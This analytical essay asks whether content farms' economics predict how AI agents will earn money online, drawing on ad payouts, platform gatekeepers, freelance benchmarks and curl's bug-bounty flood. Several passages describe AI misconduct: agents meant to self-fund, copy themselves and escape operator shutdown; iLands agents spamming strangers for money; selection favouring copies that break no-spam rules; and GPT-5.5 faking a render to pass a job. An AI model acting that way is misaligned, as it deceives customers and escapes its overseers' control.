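# What content farms predict about AI agents that try to earn money online

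## What content farms and money-earning AI agents are

A content farm is an operation that mass-produces cheap material, mainly to earn advertising money or platform payouts. Content farms have been on the web for about twenty years, and for most of that time people wrote the material. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools such as a browser, code and payments to carry out tasks with many steps. It can pick a topic, write a page, publish it and start on the next one, and some owners have begun telling their agents just to make money. If agents can do the work of the farms' workers, will they earn as much as the farms did? And will the companies that acted against the farms stop agents too?

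Content farms were still new in 2010, when Davis Shaver wrote a guide to them for the PBS site MediaShift. The companies in the guide differed considerably, but all of them assumed that online content makes money only in enormous quantities. Associated Content, which Yahoo had just bought for over $100 million, had more than 380,000 contributors. Demand Media, the best known, used an algorithm to choose titles from search data and advertisers' keywords, and freelancers wrote the articles. Choosing topics was therefore already largely automatic in 2010, and language models have since automated the writing.

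By March 2026 NewsGuard (2026), which rates the reliability of news sites, had counted 3,006 AI content farms, more than double the number a year earlier, and 300 to 500 new ones were appearing each month. NewsGuard lists a site if AI produces a substantial part of its text, the site does not clearly disclose this, and an average reader would think humans wrote the articles. This does not quite match the definition above, because the list includes 358 sites that NewsGuard ties to a pro-Russian influence operation, and propaganda sites need not make money. Much of what the farms publish is called AI slop, meaning low-quality material generated by AI in bulk, usually for money.

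Some larger published figures measure AI text in general, not just content farms. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that about 24% of crawlable web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. He and Govindan (2026), in *DeGenTWeb*, studied whole sites and found that AI text dominated 20.9% of those that first appeared in their sample of the Common Crawl web archive between January and July 2026. Many of the AI-dominated sites in their study are not content farms, because they belong to plumbers, clinics and software firms that used a model to write a website for their own business.

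### One visit, followed to the bank

The sites that He and Govindan examined include a family of 18 on recipes, home and lifestyle, each covering one narrow keyword such as eggs. Each site credits all its articles to a single invented author with an AI-generated portrait, and has between 8,358 and 26,316 posts.

That page cost very little to make. In a 2026 Mediaweek report on a network called AutoBait, researchers at the ad-verification firm DoubleVerify estimated that an entire article cost less than $2.25, with hundreds of opportunities to show an ad on it. The firms that supply the AI model and the web server could block this step by closing the owner's account, but a page about boiled eggs gives them little reason to.

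A content farm's visitors come from search engines, feeds, or ads that the farm bought. The French journalist Jean-Marc Manach told Press Gazette that dozens of people running AI news sites try to get their stories into Google Discover, a feed that recommends articles to Android users, because it is a "cash machine" that might bring them thousands a day. The money comes from ads on the page that readers reach by tapping a story, not from Discover itself.

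Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) defines "scaled content abuse" as generating many pages mainly to manipulate search rankings and not to help users, whether people, machines or both produced them. Google may rank an offending site lower or leave it out of the results. But a search engine that can demote such sites may not do so. When He and Govindan ran 10,000 how-to searches on Bing in 2025, the AI-dominated sites had a median rank of 12, against 11 for the rest.

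While the egg page loads, software offers its ad slots for sale and other software bids for them on behalf of advertisers. In this automated trade, called programmatic advertising, advertisers often do not know which sites they pay. In October 2025, an AI content farm called News 24 published a false story that Coca-Cola, which does not sponsor the Super Bowl, had threatened to drop its sponsorship of the game. NewsGuard found ads for Expedia, AT&T and GoDaddy beside the story. The advertiser, its agency, the buying platform and the exchange can each refuse to deal with a site, but some refusals would block more ads than others. MediaPost's *Study Finds AI News Sites Proliferating, Underwritten By Blue-Chip Advertisers* reported in 2023 that Google had served 356 of the 393 ads NewsGuard found on AI news sites.

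Publishers measure their income as revenue per thousand visits or views. Google's *Revenue per thousand impressions (RPM)* defines this as estimated earnings divided by page views, multiplied by 1,000, so $0.15 from 25 page views gives $6.00. At that rate, which is Google's illustration and not a measured figure for farms, the visit to the egg page earns the publisher 0.6 cents. The advertiser paid more than that. According to Google's *AdSense revenue share*, a site using AdSense, Google's ad service for publishers, keeps 80% of what remains after the buying platform's fee. When the advertiser buys through Google Ads, the site receives about 68% of the total, which implies that the buying platform takes roughly 15%.

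Nobody needs to know who owns the site until it has earned some money. Google's *Use online verification to verify your identity in AdSense* sets the usual threshold at $10, which at $6 per thousand page views takes fewer than 1,700 views. The owner must then show a government ID and either complete a face scan or wait for a code in the post. After 45 days without verification, Google stops showing ads on the site. Google's *Address verification (PIN) overview* describes a further check, of the postal address, using a six-digit number sent by ordinary mail. Owners in some countries can skip it if they have passed the online check. Finally, Google warns that its bank or an intermediary will sometimes hold a payment until the payee supplies details such as a date of birth or a passport number.

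All 18 sites in the egg family carry the same AdSense ID, so they have one payee. More than 290,000 posts depend on that account. An account like this is a payment bottleneck, meaning a point in the flow of money that few firms control and that is hard to replace.

### When the platform is also the paymaster

On a video platform the chain is shorter, because one company hosts the material, recommends it, sells the ads and pays the creator. It pays through a payout programme, which rewards creators according to views, watch time or engagement. One example is the YouTube Partner Program, which YouTube says has over 3 million creators. YouTube allots subscription money by watch time and views, then pays creators 55% of the amount allotted to long videos and 45% of the amount allotted to Shorts, its short vertical videos.

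YouTube shares ad money with a channel only once it has 1,000 subscribers and either 4,000 hours of public viewing in a year or 10 million Shorts views in 90 days. The hours and views required will double for new applicants in February 2027. Li and Banks (2026) report in *Defective, Amplified, Contested* that TikTok requires 100,000 views in the past 30 days, and they argue that such payment programmes make the big platforms funders of slop. A farm on these platforms must therefore produce content for some time without pay, whereas a web page with AdSense ads can earn from its first reader.

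Demonetisation is the loss of the right to be paid, whether or not the material is removed. TechRepublic's *YouTube Tightens Monetization Rules for AI-Generated and Low-Quality Content* (2026) reports that, under rules that took effect on July 16, 2026, AI video remains eligible for pay unless it is built on generic templates, looks mass-produced and adds nothing of the creator's own. YouTube can suspend a channel of AI-made slideshows that all follow one template from the programme, withhold its earnings or deduct them from money not yet paid out, and leave the videos up. It can also apply the suspension to every account the owner has. YouTube pauses pay for any channel without an approved AdSense account, so the slideshow channel needs AdSense approval, as the egg site does.

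### The profit of a farm

A farm's profit is its visits times its revenue per visit, minus the cost of content, the cost of bought traffic and the cost of lost accounts. For one month:

*P* = (*V* × *r*) − *C* − *T* − *L*

Here *V* is the number of visits and *r* is the revenue per visit. *C* is the cost of making the content, *T* is what the farm paid for visitors, and *L* is what it lost when platforms closed or demonetised its accounts.

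At AutoBait's $2.25 per article and Google's illustrative $6 per thousand page views, an article pays for itself after 375 visits of one page each. That may be easy if the visits are free. But if the farm pays two cents for a visitor, that visitor has to open four pages, at 0.6 cents each, before the farm gains anything, or else see far more ads on one page. Made-for-advertising (MFA) sites are therefore built to show as many ads as possible, often to visitors whose visits were bought. Adalytics' *Are Amazon and other ad tech vendors serving ANA members' ads* quotes the Association of National Advertisers, a trade group, as saying that paid traffic is the main cost of running an MFA site. Cheap AI writing lowers the cost of content, *C*, but not the cost of traffic, *T*.

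*L* depends on the removal rate, the chance that a site or account is shut or demonetised in a given month. If the rate is 10% and each closure costs the owner $300 in withheld earnings and new set-up work, *L* averages $30 a month. The real damage is larger because the closure also reduces *V* to zero until the owner has something new running.

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar condition for an AI agent. Its expected revenue over some period must at least equal the cost of running the model, plus tools, cloud servers, transaction fees and money wasted on failed attempts. An agent that meets this condition without anyone else's money is self-supporting. The paper's list of costs omits bought visitors and confiscated earnings, either of which could decide whether an agent running a content farm breaks even.

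### A tool, an employee or nobody's agent

Stories about AI making money online tend to run together three quite different arrangements.

In the most common arrangement, a person uses AI tools. The person picks the subject, registers the domain and opens the ad account, and a model writes the articles, perhaps unattended for weeks. *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, by Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues, describes AI news outlets that run with "little to no human oversight". Such a site can publish articles that nobody has checked and still have an owner who collects the money.

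An agent can also work through accounts supplied by its operator, the person or company that sets it up and provides its money. Unlike a tool, the agent chooses its own next step. A script that posts fifty egg recipes every night is still a tool, however little its owner does. An agent told to make money might switch from eggs to gardening, or give up blogging. Qu and colleagues cite a LinkedIn post by someone named Benavides, whose agent published over 2,000 blog posts and brought in about $200 within a week. The operator can still end such a venture by stopping the program or revoking its passwords.

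The last arrangement is an agent with no operator. It would hold its own money, buy its own computing and keep running if its maker abandoned it. *The Agent Economy* (2026) envisions such agents with identities independent of any human operator and their own cryptographic wallets. These wallets store digital currency that anyone with the right key can spend without giving a name. Qu and colleagues distinguish partly independent agents from fully independent ones. An agent with a full wallet, for example, may still run on one company's server, and that company can switch it off. They acknowledge that fully self-sovereign agents, which could also copy themselves elsewhere and adapt, do not exist yet.

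Whether an agent covers its costs is separate from whether it has an operator. For example, an agent could make a profit in its first week while its operator still fully controls it.

People using AI tools run nearly all known AI content farms. The evidence is partly indirect, because a web page doesn't show whether a person or an agent published it, and agents working for operators may run some of the thousands of anonymous sites. But Manach describes people chasing Discover traffic. He and Govindan found that sharing an AdSense ID was about twice as common among AI-dominated sites as among others (17.3% against 8.8%), as one would expect if owners run sites in batches. To collect more than trivial sums from AdSense, a site's owner has also normally had to provide somebody's identity papers.

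### Why the farms are a plausible guide

Content farms sell ad space to advertisers who never meet them. A bidding program buys the space for a fraction of a cent, so checking each sale by hand would cost more than the sale is worth. This suits a seller like an AI agent, which has no face, references or work history. But a client who hires a freelancer reads the work and can send it back. Agents resemble farms least at the end of the chain, where a farm's owner could show a passport and an agent has none.

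Three views of how AI agents will earn money are worth testing against the record of content farms. Qu and colleagues expect agents to cover their own costs soon, because running costs are falling and an agent needs only one narrow line of profitable work. The gatekeeper view, by contrast, is that the few companies that control traffic, ad sales and payouts will decide how much agents earn, as they did with the farms. Others doubt that content farms are the right model, and expect the agents that support themselves to do so by selling useful work to customers who check it.

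## The case that AI agents will pay their own way

Qu and colleagues, four computer scientists in Singapore and Berkeley, warn that agents able to support themselves are a "near-term possibility". They start from two trends: agents can carry out longer projects with less help, and software has more ways to earn money online. Once an agent earns enough to rent its own computing, it can keep running after the person who launched it has lost interest or disappeared. In the paper, the agent pursues a goal that its developer chose, such as steady revenue, and pays the server bill because it can't earn anything while switched off. It doesn't have to be conscious or want anything for itself to do this.

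On their project page, Qu and colleagues list three ways an agent might earn money: freelance work, trading, and mass-producing content for platforms that pay for it. Content farms already do the third, so their record is most relevant to that one. The agents in *The Agent Economy* would also use their earnings to buy computing, although for now a person still holds the bank account or the keys.

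### Four levels and two conditions

Qu and colleagues divide the path to full independence into four levels.

| Level | What the agent can do | What can still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Use tools and work for long stretches, on an operator's accounts and money | The operator ends the program or revokes its passwords |
| 2 | Hold its own money and earn at least what it spends | The host closes its server, or a company closes an account that it needs |
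| 3 | Start copies of itself on other servers and pass on its keys and memory | Companies shut copies faster than new ones start, or conditions change and it can't adapt |
| 4 | Rewrite its own strategy and code when conditions change | No single company or person |

An agent at Level 2 is self-supporting, so it meets the paper's break-even condition:

expected revenue ≥ inference + tools + cloud servers + transaction fees + failed attempts

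Running the model, known as inference, can be expensive even when an agent achieves nothing. Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) ran six agents for about twelve weeks in *OpenLife*, gave each a fixed budget, and treated an agent that used up its budget as dead. Early on, their software woke an agent every five minutes. Each waking cost a few cents, and most of the daily budget went on waking up and going back to sleep.

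At Level 3 what survives is a line of copies, and any one copy is expendable. The line lasts if

rate of new copies > rate of takedowns

The paper doesn't estimate either rate, but made-up numbers can show how the condition works. Suppose that each month, for every copy running, 0.3 new copies start and companies shut down 0.2. The expected number of copies then grows by about 10% a month. A line that starts with one agent could still eventually die out by chance. In the standard model of random births and deaths, the probability of this is the takedown rate divided by the copying rate, which here is two in three.

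The two conditions also depend on each other, because copies cost money. A new copy needs a server, a starting balance and probably some accounts, and its parent must pay for them out of what it earns beyond its running costs. If a copy costs $50 to set up and there are 0.2 takedowns a month for every copy running, each agent has to earn $10 a month after running costs to keep their number steady. An agent that only breaks even satisfies the first condition but can't afford a replacement, so a line of such agents won't last unless nobody is shutting them down or somebody else pays for new copies.

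Qu and colleagues argue that developers have a financial reason to build agents they might not be able to control. They say agents already lose income when platforms suspend accounts or change their rules, so an agent that depends less on any one platform should earn more in the long run. The developer can also keep a share, either by having all the copies use a single wallet that the developer set up, or by giving each copy its own wallet and taking part of its surplus as a kind of tax. Qu and colleagues expect both arrangements to appear before agents that keep everything they earn. The single wallet resembles the egg family's single AdSense account, since one person could cut off the money to every copy at once.

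### Two thousand posts for $200

The paper's only example of an agent making money from mass-produced content is Benavides's blogging agent from LinkedIn, which reportedly earned $200 for a week's 2,000 posts, or about 10 cents a post. At Google's illustrative rate of $6 per thousand page views, earning $200 takes about 33,000 views, or 17 per post. Even posts with very few readers could reach that number, so the revenue is believable.

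It is much harder to tell whether the agent made a profit, because the paper doesn't give its costs. Elsewhere, the paper cites a figure of about a dollar an hour for running an agent on MiniMax M2.5, a cheap Chinese model, in some configurations. At that price, an agent running all week would spend $168 on the model and have $32 of its $200 left for other costs. If it wrote a post every minute, it would finish its 2,000 posts in about 33 hours and spend only $33. But if each post cost $2.25, DoubleVerify's upper estimate for an AutoBait article, the agent would spend $4,500. It could therefore have made a decent profit or lost more than $4,000.

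The paper also doesn't name the platform that paid or the account holder. These details matter because in the paper's own scheme, customers pay directly into a cryptocurrency wallet that the agent controls. But if the platform was AdSense, Google would normally have asked for a government ID well before the account reached $200, and Benavides, who built the agent, could have shown one. Without evidence of some other arrangement, the natural reading is that a Level 1 agent earned well for a week through its operator's account.

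Selection is also a problem, because people whose agents earned nothing have little reason to announce it on LinkedIn. One week is too short to judge a content farm. Old posts can keep earning for months at almost no cost, so the $200 figure may understate the business's returns. But the platform could also demonetise the account in the second week.

One of the OpenLife agents, which chose the name sami, has published fuller accounts on a blog. *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*, posted under the name samiopenlife, reports that it ran on $30 a day and earned a single payment, $50 in its second week for building a client's bot. Even in that week, it earned less than a quarter of its budget. It also tried writing, but dev.to, a site for programmers, banned it after about a month of posts, and Zenn, a similar Japanese site, suspended its account, both without giving a reason.

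An agent's own financial records are not a very reliable source, but Masumori and colleagues report similar results. Their agents posted in bulk but got little response, platforms blocked the agents' ways of making money, and people had to create the agents' accounts and repair their failures. When the researchers mapped sami's memory, one of the main clusters was "Monetization Dead Ends".

But this is only weak evidence against a leaner agent. Sami's designers built it to persist and develop, and it spent part of its budget on essays about memory and identity. A program that only published egg recipes could run on far less than $30 a day. Still, sami reported both its spending and its earnings, while Benavides's example includes only earnings.

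### Narrow niches and good weeks

Qu and colleagues accept that there is little evidence of agents supporting themselves for long. They cite the Remote Labor Index, which tests agents on freelance projects. A leading agent in 2025 completed 2.5% of the work to an acceptable standard. Small errors build up over long projects, and an agent that edits its own instructions may break something that used to work. Nobody had a good benchmark that measured income and running costs together. Most existing agents with their own wallets depend on one source of income, usually meme coins, which are cryptocurrencies based on internet jokes.

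They reply that an agent can support itself in just one narrow line of work, or only in certain periods. As models become cheaper to run, more kinds of work will bring in more than they cost.

The part about niches seems right as a matter of arithmetic, and content farms illustrate it. The people running the egg site didn't need to be good writers or good at business in general, as long as their pages about eggs earned more than they cost. But falling costs help only if revenue holds up. When one agent's costs fall, its rivals' costs fall too, and they can all publish more pages to compete for the same readers and advertising money.

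The part about limited periods is weaker. Almost any business can show a profit in a well-chosen week. Server bills are also due in bad weeks, so an agent without an operator has to save enough in good periods to cover them. An agent whose operator pays the bills in bad weeks isn't self-supporting.

Another objection is that cloud companies, platforms and governments will stop such agents. Qu and colleagues reply that central control can make self-sovereign agents rarer, but some will still find a way to operate. They add that even a few could matter a great deal, as early malware did, and that legal penalties may not deter someone who launches an agent anonymously or as an experiment.

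The farms' history fits this reply fairly well, since platforms have acted against them for years and NewsGuard's count of them was still growing in 2026. But the farms survived mostly because people kept them running. When a platform closes a farm's account, a person with a passport can open another or ask a relative to do it. An agent would have to open a new account without help, and the farms' survival doesn't show that it could.

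The reply also makes the claim much weaker. If the claim is only that some agents will exist somewhere, a single agent that pays its server bill for a month is enough to make it true. That would be remarkable, but it would be little evidence of whether agents can earn money on the scale of content farms.

### Agents that copy themselves

A further argument, which became prominent in early 2026, is that a few successful agents might become many by copying themselves, a possibility called personality self-replication. The argument concerns agents built on OpenClaw, free software that lets a language model work on long tasks. A handful of text files, which hold an agent's character, instructions and memories, distinguish it from other such agents. The core files total about 50 kilobytes, while the weights of a large language model (the numbers that make it up) can take a terabyte, 20 million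 times as much. Stealing and running a model is therefore difficult, but copying an agent's files takes about a second.

Copies would not stay identical for long, because agents edit their own text files. Some versions would be better than others at earning money and would pay for more copies. After many rounds of this natural selection, most of the surviving agents would descend from good earners, even if no one had set out to design one.

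Conway Research's *Automaton* is free software for building agents that are meant to pay their own way. Each agent starts with a wallet and an instruction from its creator. It switches to a cheaper model when its balance runs low and stops when the balance reaches zero. A successful agent pays for a "child" agent with its own wallet, and according to the project's documentation, "selection pressure decides which lineages survive". The documentation describes this design but includes no figures on how many agents have earned enough to have children. The software also lets the creator add money, so an agent may still be running on its creator's money rather than its own earnings.

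The argument has a gap when applied to content farming. Copying an agent's files is almost free, but the copy doesn't get its parent's readers, search ranking or standing with an ad network, and these may be what made the parent profitable. If a blog about eggs does well and its agent makes ten copies, the ten new blogs start with no visitors and compete with the first one for the same readers. Each copy also needs a way to get paid, and sharing the parent's account would leave them with the same bottleneck as the egg family.

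Selection also favours whatever brings in money, whether or not it is useful. Conway Research forbids its agents to spam or deceive, and requires them to accept death rather than harm anyone. But if spam made money, selection would favour a copy that ignored these rules.

There has been no long-running test of whether AI agents can pay their own way, but there is some evidence of what they do when they need money. On iLands, a platform where people set up agents that must earn the tokens they run on, agents began emailing strangers. Koebler (2026), in *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide*, describes offers to fact-check an article for $20 and, for a fee, to explain what an AI agent is. Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, received about 40 such emails in a week, most of which asked for money in some way. The platform's founder, Kaixin Tang, said it had not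 told the agents to do this. One agent emailed journalists to offer the story "AI agents are selling; almost nobody's buying", which suggests that the emails weren't working very well.

Even so, only 173 of the more than 27,000 iLands agents had run out of tokens, according to a statement from Tang that the journalist Ernie Smith (2026) shared on September 10. This doesn't show that the agents were supporting themselves, because an agent can last 13 to 43 days without earning anything. Each one starts with 3,000 to 10,000 tokens and spends about 230 a day. At Tang's rate of 1,000 tokens to the dollar, running all the agents costs roughly $6,200 a day, and the company was paying much of that itself.

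### What would count for and against it

If Qu and colleagues are right, the first convincing case will probably be an agent that repeats one cheap task and earns slightly more than it spends. Its accounts would have to cover several months and include all five costs in the paper, plus the cost of any visitors it bought and any earnings that platforms withheld. Its income should come from readers, advertisers or customers, because donations from people who like the idea of a self-supporting agent, or top-ups from its operator, wouldn't show that it had a business.

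More such agents should then appear as models get cheaper. After a platform removes some, their number should recover without people opening new accounts for them. The removal rates of content farms give some idea of how quickly the agents would have to replace those removed.

Failures by individual agents count against the paper's argument less than they might seem to, because it requires only that some agents succeed. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents told to make as much money as possible earned nothing in 72 hours and spent about $2,800 on inference. This is evidence against expecting a capable model to make money as soon as it has a computer and a bank balance, but three days is hardly enough time to build a blog's readership.

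Continued losses would be more damaging to this view if the price of running agents fell sharply. They would suggest that competition was reducing agents' revenue as fast as their costs fell, or that agents lacked something a cheaper model can't supply, such as customers' trust. It would also count against the view if every profitable agent relied on a person's account and stopped earning when that person left. The paper sets no date for its "near-term possibility", so no single year without a self-supporting agent can refute it, but each such year should lower our confidence.

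The essay *on the loose*, which takes up the idea of self-sovereign agents, calls their arrival inevitable but the size of their labour market "deeply unclear". Agents competing for online gig work may bid its price down to "subsistence", and some would turn to crime because it pays better. An agent doing honest work at that price could cover its monthly bills yet never have the $50 to copy itself before a host shut it down.

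## Two reasons to doubt it: gatekeepers and paid work

An agent can write a thousand pages without anyone's permission, but it needs a search engine to list them and an ad network to pay for them. Some sceptics think these gatekeepers largely determine how much agents can earn, though Qu and colleagues expect some agents to get round them. Other sceptics think the comparison with content farms is a mistake, because an agent that can do skilled work has better ways to make money than running ads on web pages.

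### What the gatekeepers control

Better AI models make a farm's content cheaper but do much less for the other parts of its profit, which depend largely on gatekeepers. Search engines and feeds determine most of the visits. Ad networks and payout programmes largely determine the revenue per visit, and the same companies' enforcement determines the losses from closed accounts. Even an agent that can write articles for free earns nothing if no network will pay for the visits.

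Only a few companies hold these positions, so one decision can affect thousands of sites. Google's 2011 Panda update cut the search traffic of many farms at once. That same year, researchers who traced sales of goods advertised in email spam found that a handful of banks handled nearly all the payments. A farm that loses its ad network can apply to another, but the next one may pay less or ask for the same identity papers.

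These companies could also be harder on agents than they were on the people who ran farms. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025), a paper by five economists on AI agents as market participants, describes how platforms already block agents through lawsuits and terms of service. Platforms may slow down outside agents, or eventually admit only their own. The economists also expect platforms to charge for actions that used to be free, such as posting, because agents can do them in bulk. Benavides's blogging agent earned about 10 cents a post, so a 10-cent fee would have taken all its revenue, while a person who posts once a day would pay about $3 a month.

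If this is right, agents will earn roughly what a few companies are willing to let them earn, however good the models become.

But the gatekeepers make money from cheap content too. At its published shares, Google keeps about $470 for every $1,000 that a farm earns from AdSense ads bought through Google Ads. Closing the farm wouldn't cost Google all of that, since the advertiser might spend the money on another page that carries Google's ads. Farms can also cost Google money if they drive away searchers or advertisers. Still, a company in this position has no obvious reason to remove every farm, and it may prefer to remove only those that people complain about.

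This leaves the gatekeepers in charge but makes it much less clear that agents will earn little, because the companies might allow quite a lot. Anyone who holds the view therefore needs to predict how much the companies will allow. Otherwise the view fits any outcome, because an agent's earnings, high or low, can always be attributed to what the gatekeepers tolerated.

Gatekeepers also have to recognise an agent before they can refuse it. As Shahidi and colleagues point out, a person can log in and then hand the session to an agent, or open new accounts after a ban. More capable agents can imitate human browsing. Gatekeepers are probably strongest at the point of payment, where a false name isn't enough.

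### Selling work instead of attention

A content farm gets paid when a page loads, before the reader has found out whether the recipe on it works, whereas a freelancer usually gets paid after the client has looked at the work. On the paid-work view, agents will increasingly earn money the way freelancers do, so we can learn little about them from the history of farms. Farms profit from material that nobody checks, but a client who checks has a reason to pay more for better work and to come back.

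Shahidi and colleagues give some economic reasons to expect such a market. Finding a supplier, agreeing a price and making sure the work gets done all take time, and these transaction costs prevent many small deals. An agent can ask dozens of suppliers for quotes at once and keep going after repeated failures. They expect agents to be adopted first where people already hire go-betweens, as in property and recruitment, or where big platforms match strangers, as Airbnb does. They also expect agents to take on jobs that nobody would have bothered to pay a person for, and none of this income would depend on advertising.

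The same paper gives a good reason to think that the agents won't keep much of it. Human agents can charge a percentage of a sale partly because the best ones are scarce. Software costs nothing to copy, so the supply of AI agents is "virtually unconstrained", and they don't need a wage. If an agent can do a job for $5 of computing, it can't charge $20 for long, because anyone can start a copy that charges $10, and another copy can undercut that one. Prices may hold up better where a larger computing budget buys a better result, for example in a high-stakes negotiation. Elsewhere, the economists think that some agents may be free to use and funded by ads, so they would still depend on the advertisers they were supposed to do without.

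### A market run by agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested whether agents could trade at all. In December 2025, Claude, the company's AI model, interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to sell and buy. Each employee then got a Claude agent with $100 to spend, and for a week the agents posted listings and haggled in the company's chat system. Nobody could step in or approve a deal. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once and told employees only afterwards which one was real. The agents in the real one made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, or about $22 each, and the employees met to swap the goods.

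In two of the versions, each person's agent was randomly assigned to run on either Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's leading model, or Haiku 4.5, its smallest. Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more on average and paid $2.45 less when buying, in a market where the median price was $12. It sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike for $38. But people rated the two models' deals as equally fair, and 11 of the 28 people who had each model once preferred Haiku's deals. This is a problem for the paid-work view, because it is hard to charge more for a better agent if customers don't notice that it is better.

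In the experiment, agents traded on behalf of people, and none funded itself from its profits. The snowboards and the money belonged to the employees, who had volunteered and were dealing with colleagues. Anthropic notes that it didn't make the market especially competitive. One agent bought itself 19 ping-pong balls for $3, but only because its user had told it to spend up to $5 on a gift.

Forty-six percent of participants said they would pay for such an agent, which is the nearest thing to a business in the results. They probably shouldn't pay much. Each person made about 2.7 sales and 2.7 purchases in the real market, so at that rate Opus's better prices would have been worth about $14 a person over the week.

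### Work that a client would accept

To support itself through paid work, an agent has to produce something a client will pay for. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) measured how often agents could do that. It used 240 finished projects, mostly from freelancers on Upwork, including animations, floor plans and audio edits. Half had taken the professional at least 11.5 hours, and the average price was $633. Each agent got the original brief and files. Three people then compared its work with the professional's and judged whether a reasonable client would accept it.

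The 2.5% that Qu and colleagues cite was the best score in October 2025. It belonged to an agent called Manus, which succeeded on six projects. Those six were worth $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or about $287 each, so Manus succeeded mainly on the cheaper ones. No client paid for this work, and the dollar figures are what the professionals had charged.

Scores have risen quickly since then. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% by July 2026, ahead of Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. Fable 5 also tops the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. Anthropic and OpenAI have released newer models since, so 15.8% probably understates what agents can do now.

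At a 15.8% acceptance rate and the average price of $633, an agent that took every job and got paid only for accepted work would earn about $100 per attempt. The testers let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each project. An agent that spent the full $150 every time would lose money, but one that spent half would make a profit. If it succeeded mainly on cheap projects, as Manus did, it would earn only about $45 per attempt and would have to spend less than that to make a profit.

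A sensible agent would take only the kinds of work it does well, which in 2025 included sound editing, logos and written reports. But it would also have to judge whether its work was good enough to hand in, which AI models do poorly. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and tuned it to match human verdicts on older models. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people had passed 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 was supposed to produce a 3D model of a bathroom and a realistic picture of it. It made a crude model and used an image generator to make an attractive picture separately, so a client who looked only at the picture might well have paid.

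The index also leaves out a good part of a freelancer's job. Its designers excluded work that involves dealing with the client or a team, and no agent had to win a project against other bidders. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) similarly argues that the tasks in this index and two others are so self-contained that a high score wouldn't mean AI could do the whole job.

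Winning clients on quality may be getting harder. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a study by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of 2.26 million Upwork contracts from 2021 to early 2026. Demand for the kinds of work most exposed to language models fell by about 7% after ChatGPT appeared. Freelancers' education, job history and ratings became worse predictors of who would get hired, while their hourly rate became a better one. This could help an agent, which has no job history and can charge little, but it would be competing mainly on price, and every copy of it could charge just as little. However, OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* found larger budgets for AI-related projects on Upwork.

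### The flood at curl

Checking protects buyers only if they have the resources to do it. Some software projects pay bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting security flaws, only after confirming that the flaw is real. If the paid-work view is right, bad work should earn little in such a market.

The best-documented case is curl, a free data-transfer program that has perhaps 30 billion installations. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, describes what happened in posts on daniel.haxx.se, including *The pressure*. From April 2019 to January 2026, curl's bug bounty turned up 87 confirmed flaws and paid out over $100,000, or about $1,150 per flaw. In the early years, more than 15% of reports were real. In 2025 the share fell below 5%, as people sent in reports that AI models had written and often made up. Stenberg describes users passing on a model's output, so most of these reports came from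 people using AI, not from agents acting alone.

The reward made this worthwhile even for a sender who was nearly always wrong. With a reward of $1,150, a report with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right is worth $1.15 on average to its sender, and a model may write one for less.

Most of the burden fell on the people who read the reports. According to *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025), curl had a security team of seven, and assessing a report took several of them anything from hours to days. When 15% of reports were real, the team had to read about seven to find one flaw, and at 5% it had to read 20. If each report took three hours of somebody's time, which is a made-up figure, the time needed to find a flaw rose from about 20 hours to 60. Convincing reports took longest to dismiss. In December 2023, Stenberg read a piece of code three times looking for a nonexistent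 flaw that a neatly written report had described, and closed the case that afternoon after repeated questions.

The curl project tried several remedies before it stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026. According to LWN, Stenberg asked senders to declare whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He banned some of them, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming worked a little better. He decided against charging a fee to submit a report because international payments are a nuisance and a fee might deter people who had found a real problem.

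The number of reports dropped for a while, but by spring more than one a day was arriving, faster than ever, and this time they were good. Stenberg put the share of real flaws back at around 15% or 16%, according to daily.dev's summary of his post *High-Quality Chaos*. In October Stenberg (2026) wrote in his weekly email that about 10 reports a day had come in over several days. Good reports take more work than bad ones because the team has to understand them and can't safely ignore them. Stenberg (2026) explained in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that the team was so overloaded that it began handling all but the serious flaws in public, hoping that outsiders would help.

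Some of the reports now come from automated systems. curl had signed up for a scanning service run by Anthropic, which sent it 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email on November 5. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, counts five as real vulnerabilities and 36 as ordinary bugs.

The slop reports count against the paid-work view, because checking stopped them from earning money but took so much work that curl could not keep paying for reports. The good reports may count against it even more. Quality recovered, but the price stayed at zero because curl was getting more good reports for free than it could handle, so an agent that finds a real flaw in curl today does useful work without being paid for it by curl.

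Other buyers may do better than curl, a free project with a small team. HackerOne, which hosted curl's bounty, found no similar rise in reports to comparable projects (Ruby, Node and Rails) in the year before the bounty ended. Checking also takes much less time in some markets. The people who judged projects for Mazeika and colleagues took about 11 minutes on average, with a professional's version for comparison.

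Automatic checks help, too. In January 2026, Stenberg wasn't worried about code that strangers submitted to curl, because around 200 automated tests could reject bad code before anyone had to read it. By October, the project was getting so much AI-assisted code that it limited each contributor to two open proposals. Even a buyer with good tests may end up limiting who can sell to it and how much, and then the seller faces a gatekeeper again.

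### What each view predicts

If the gatekeeper view is right, agents' income should depend more on companies' rules than on progress in AI. A change in one ad network's policy would cut the earnings of many agents in the same month, while a much better model would make little difference. Agents that work through a verified person's accounts should earn far more than equally capable agents without such accounts. It would be strong evidence against this view if agents regularly lost their main accounts and, without a person's help, were earning as much as before a month later.

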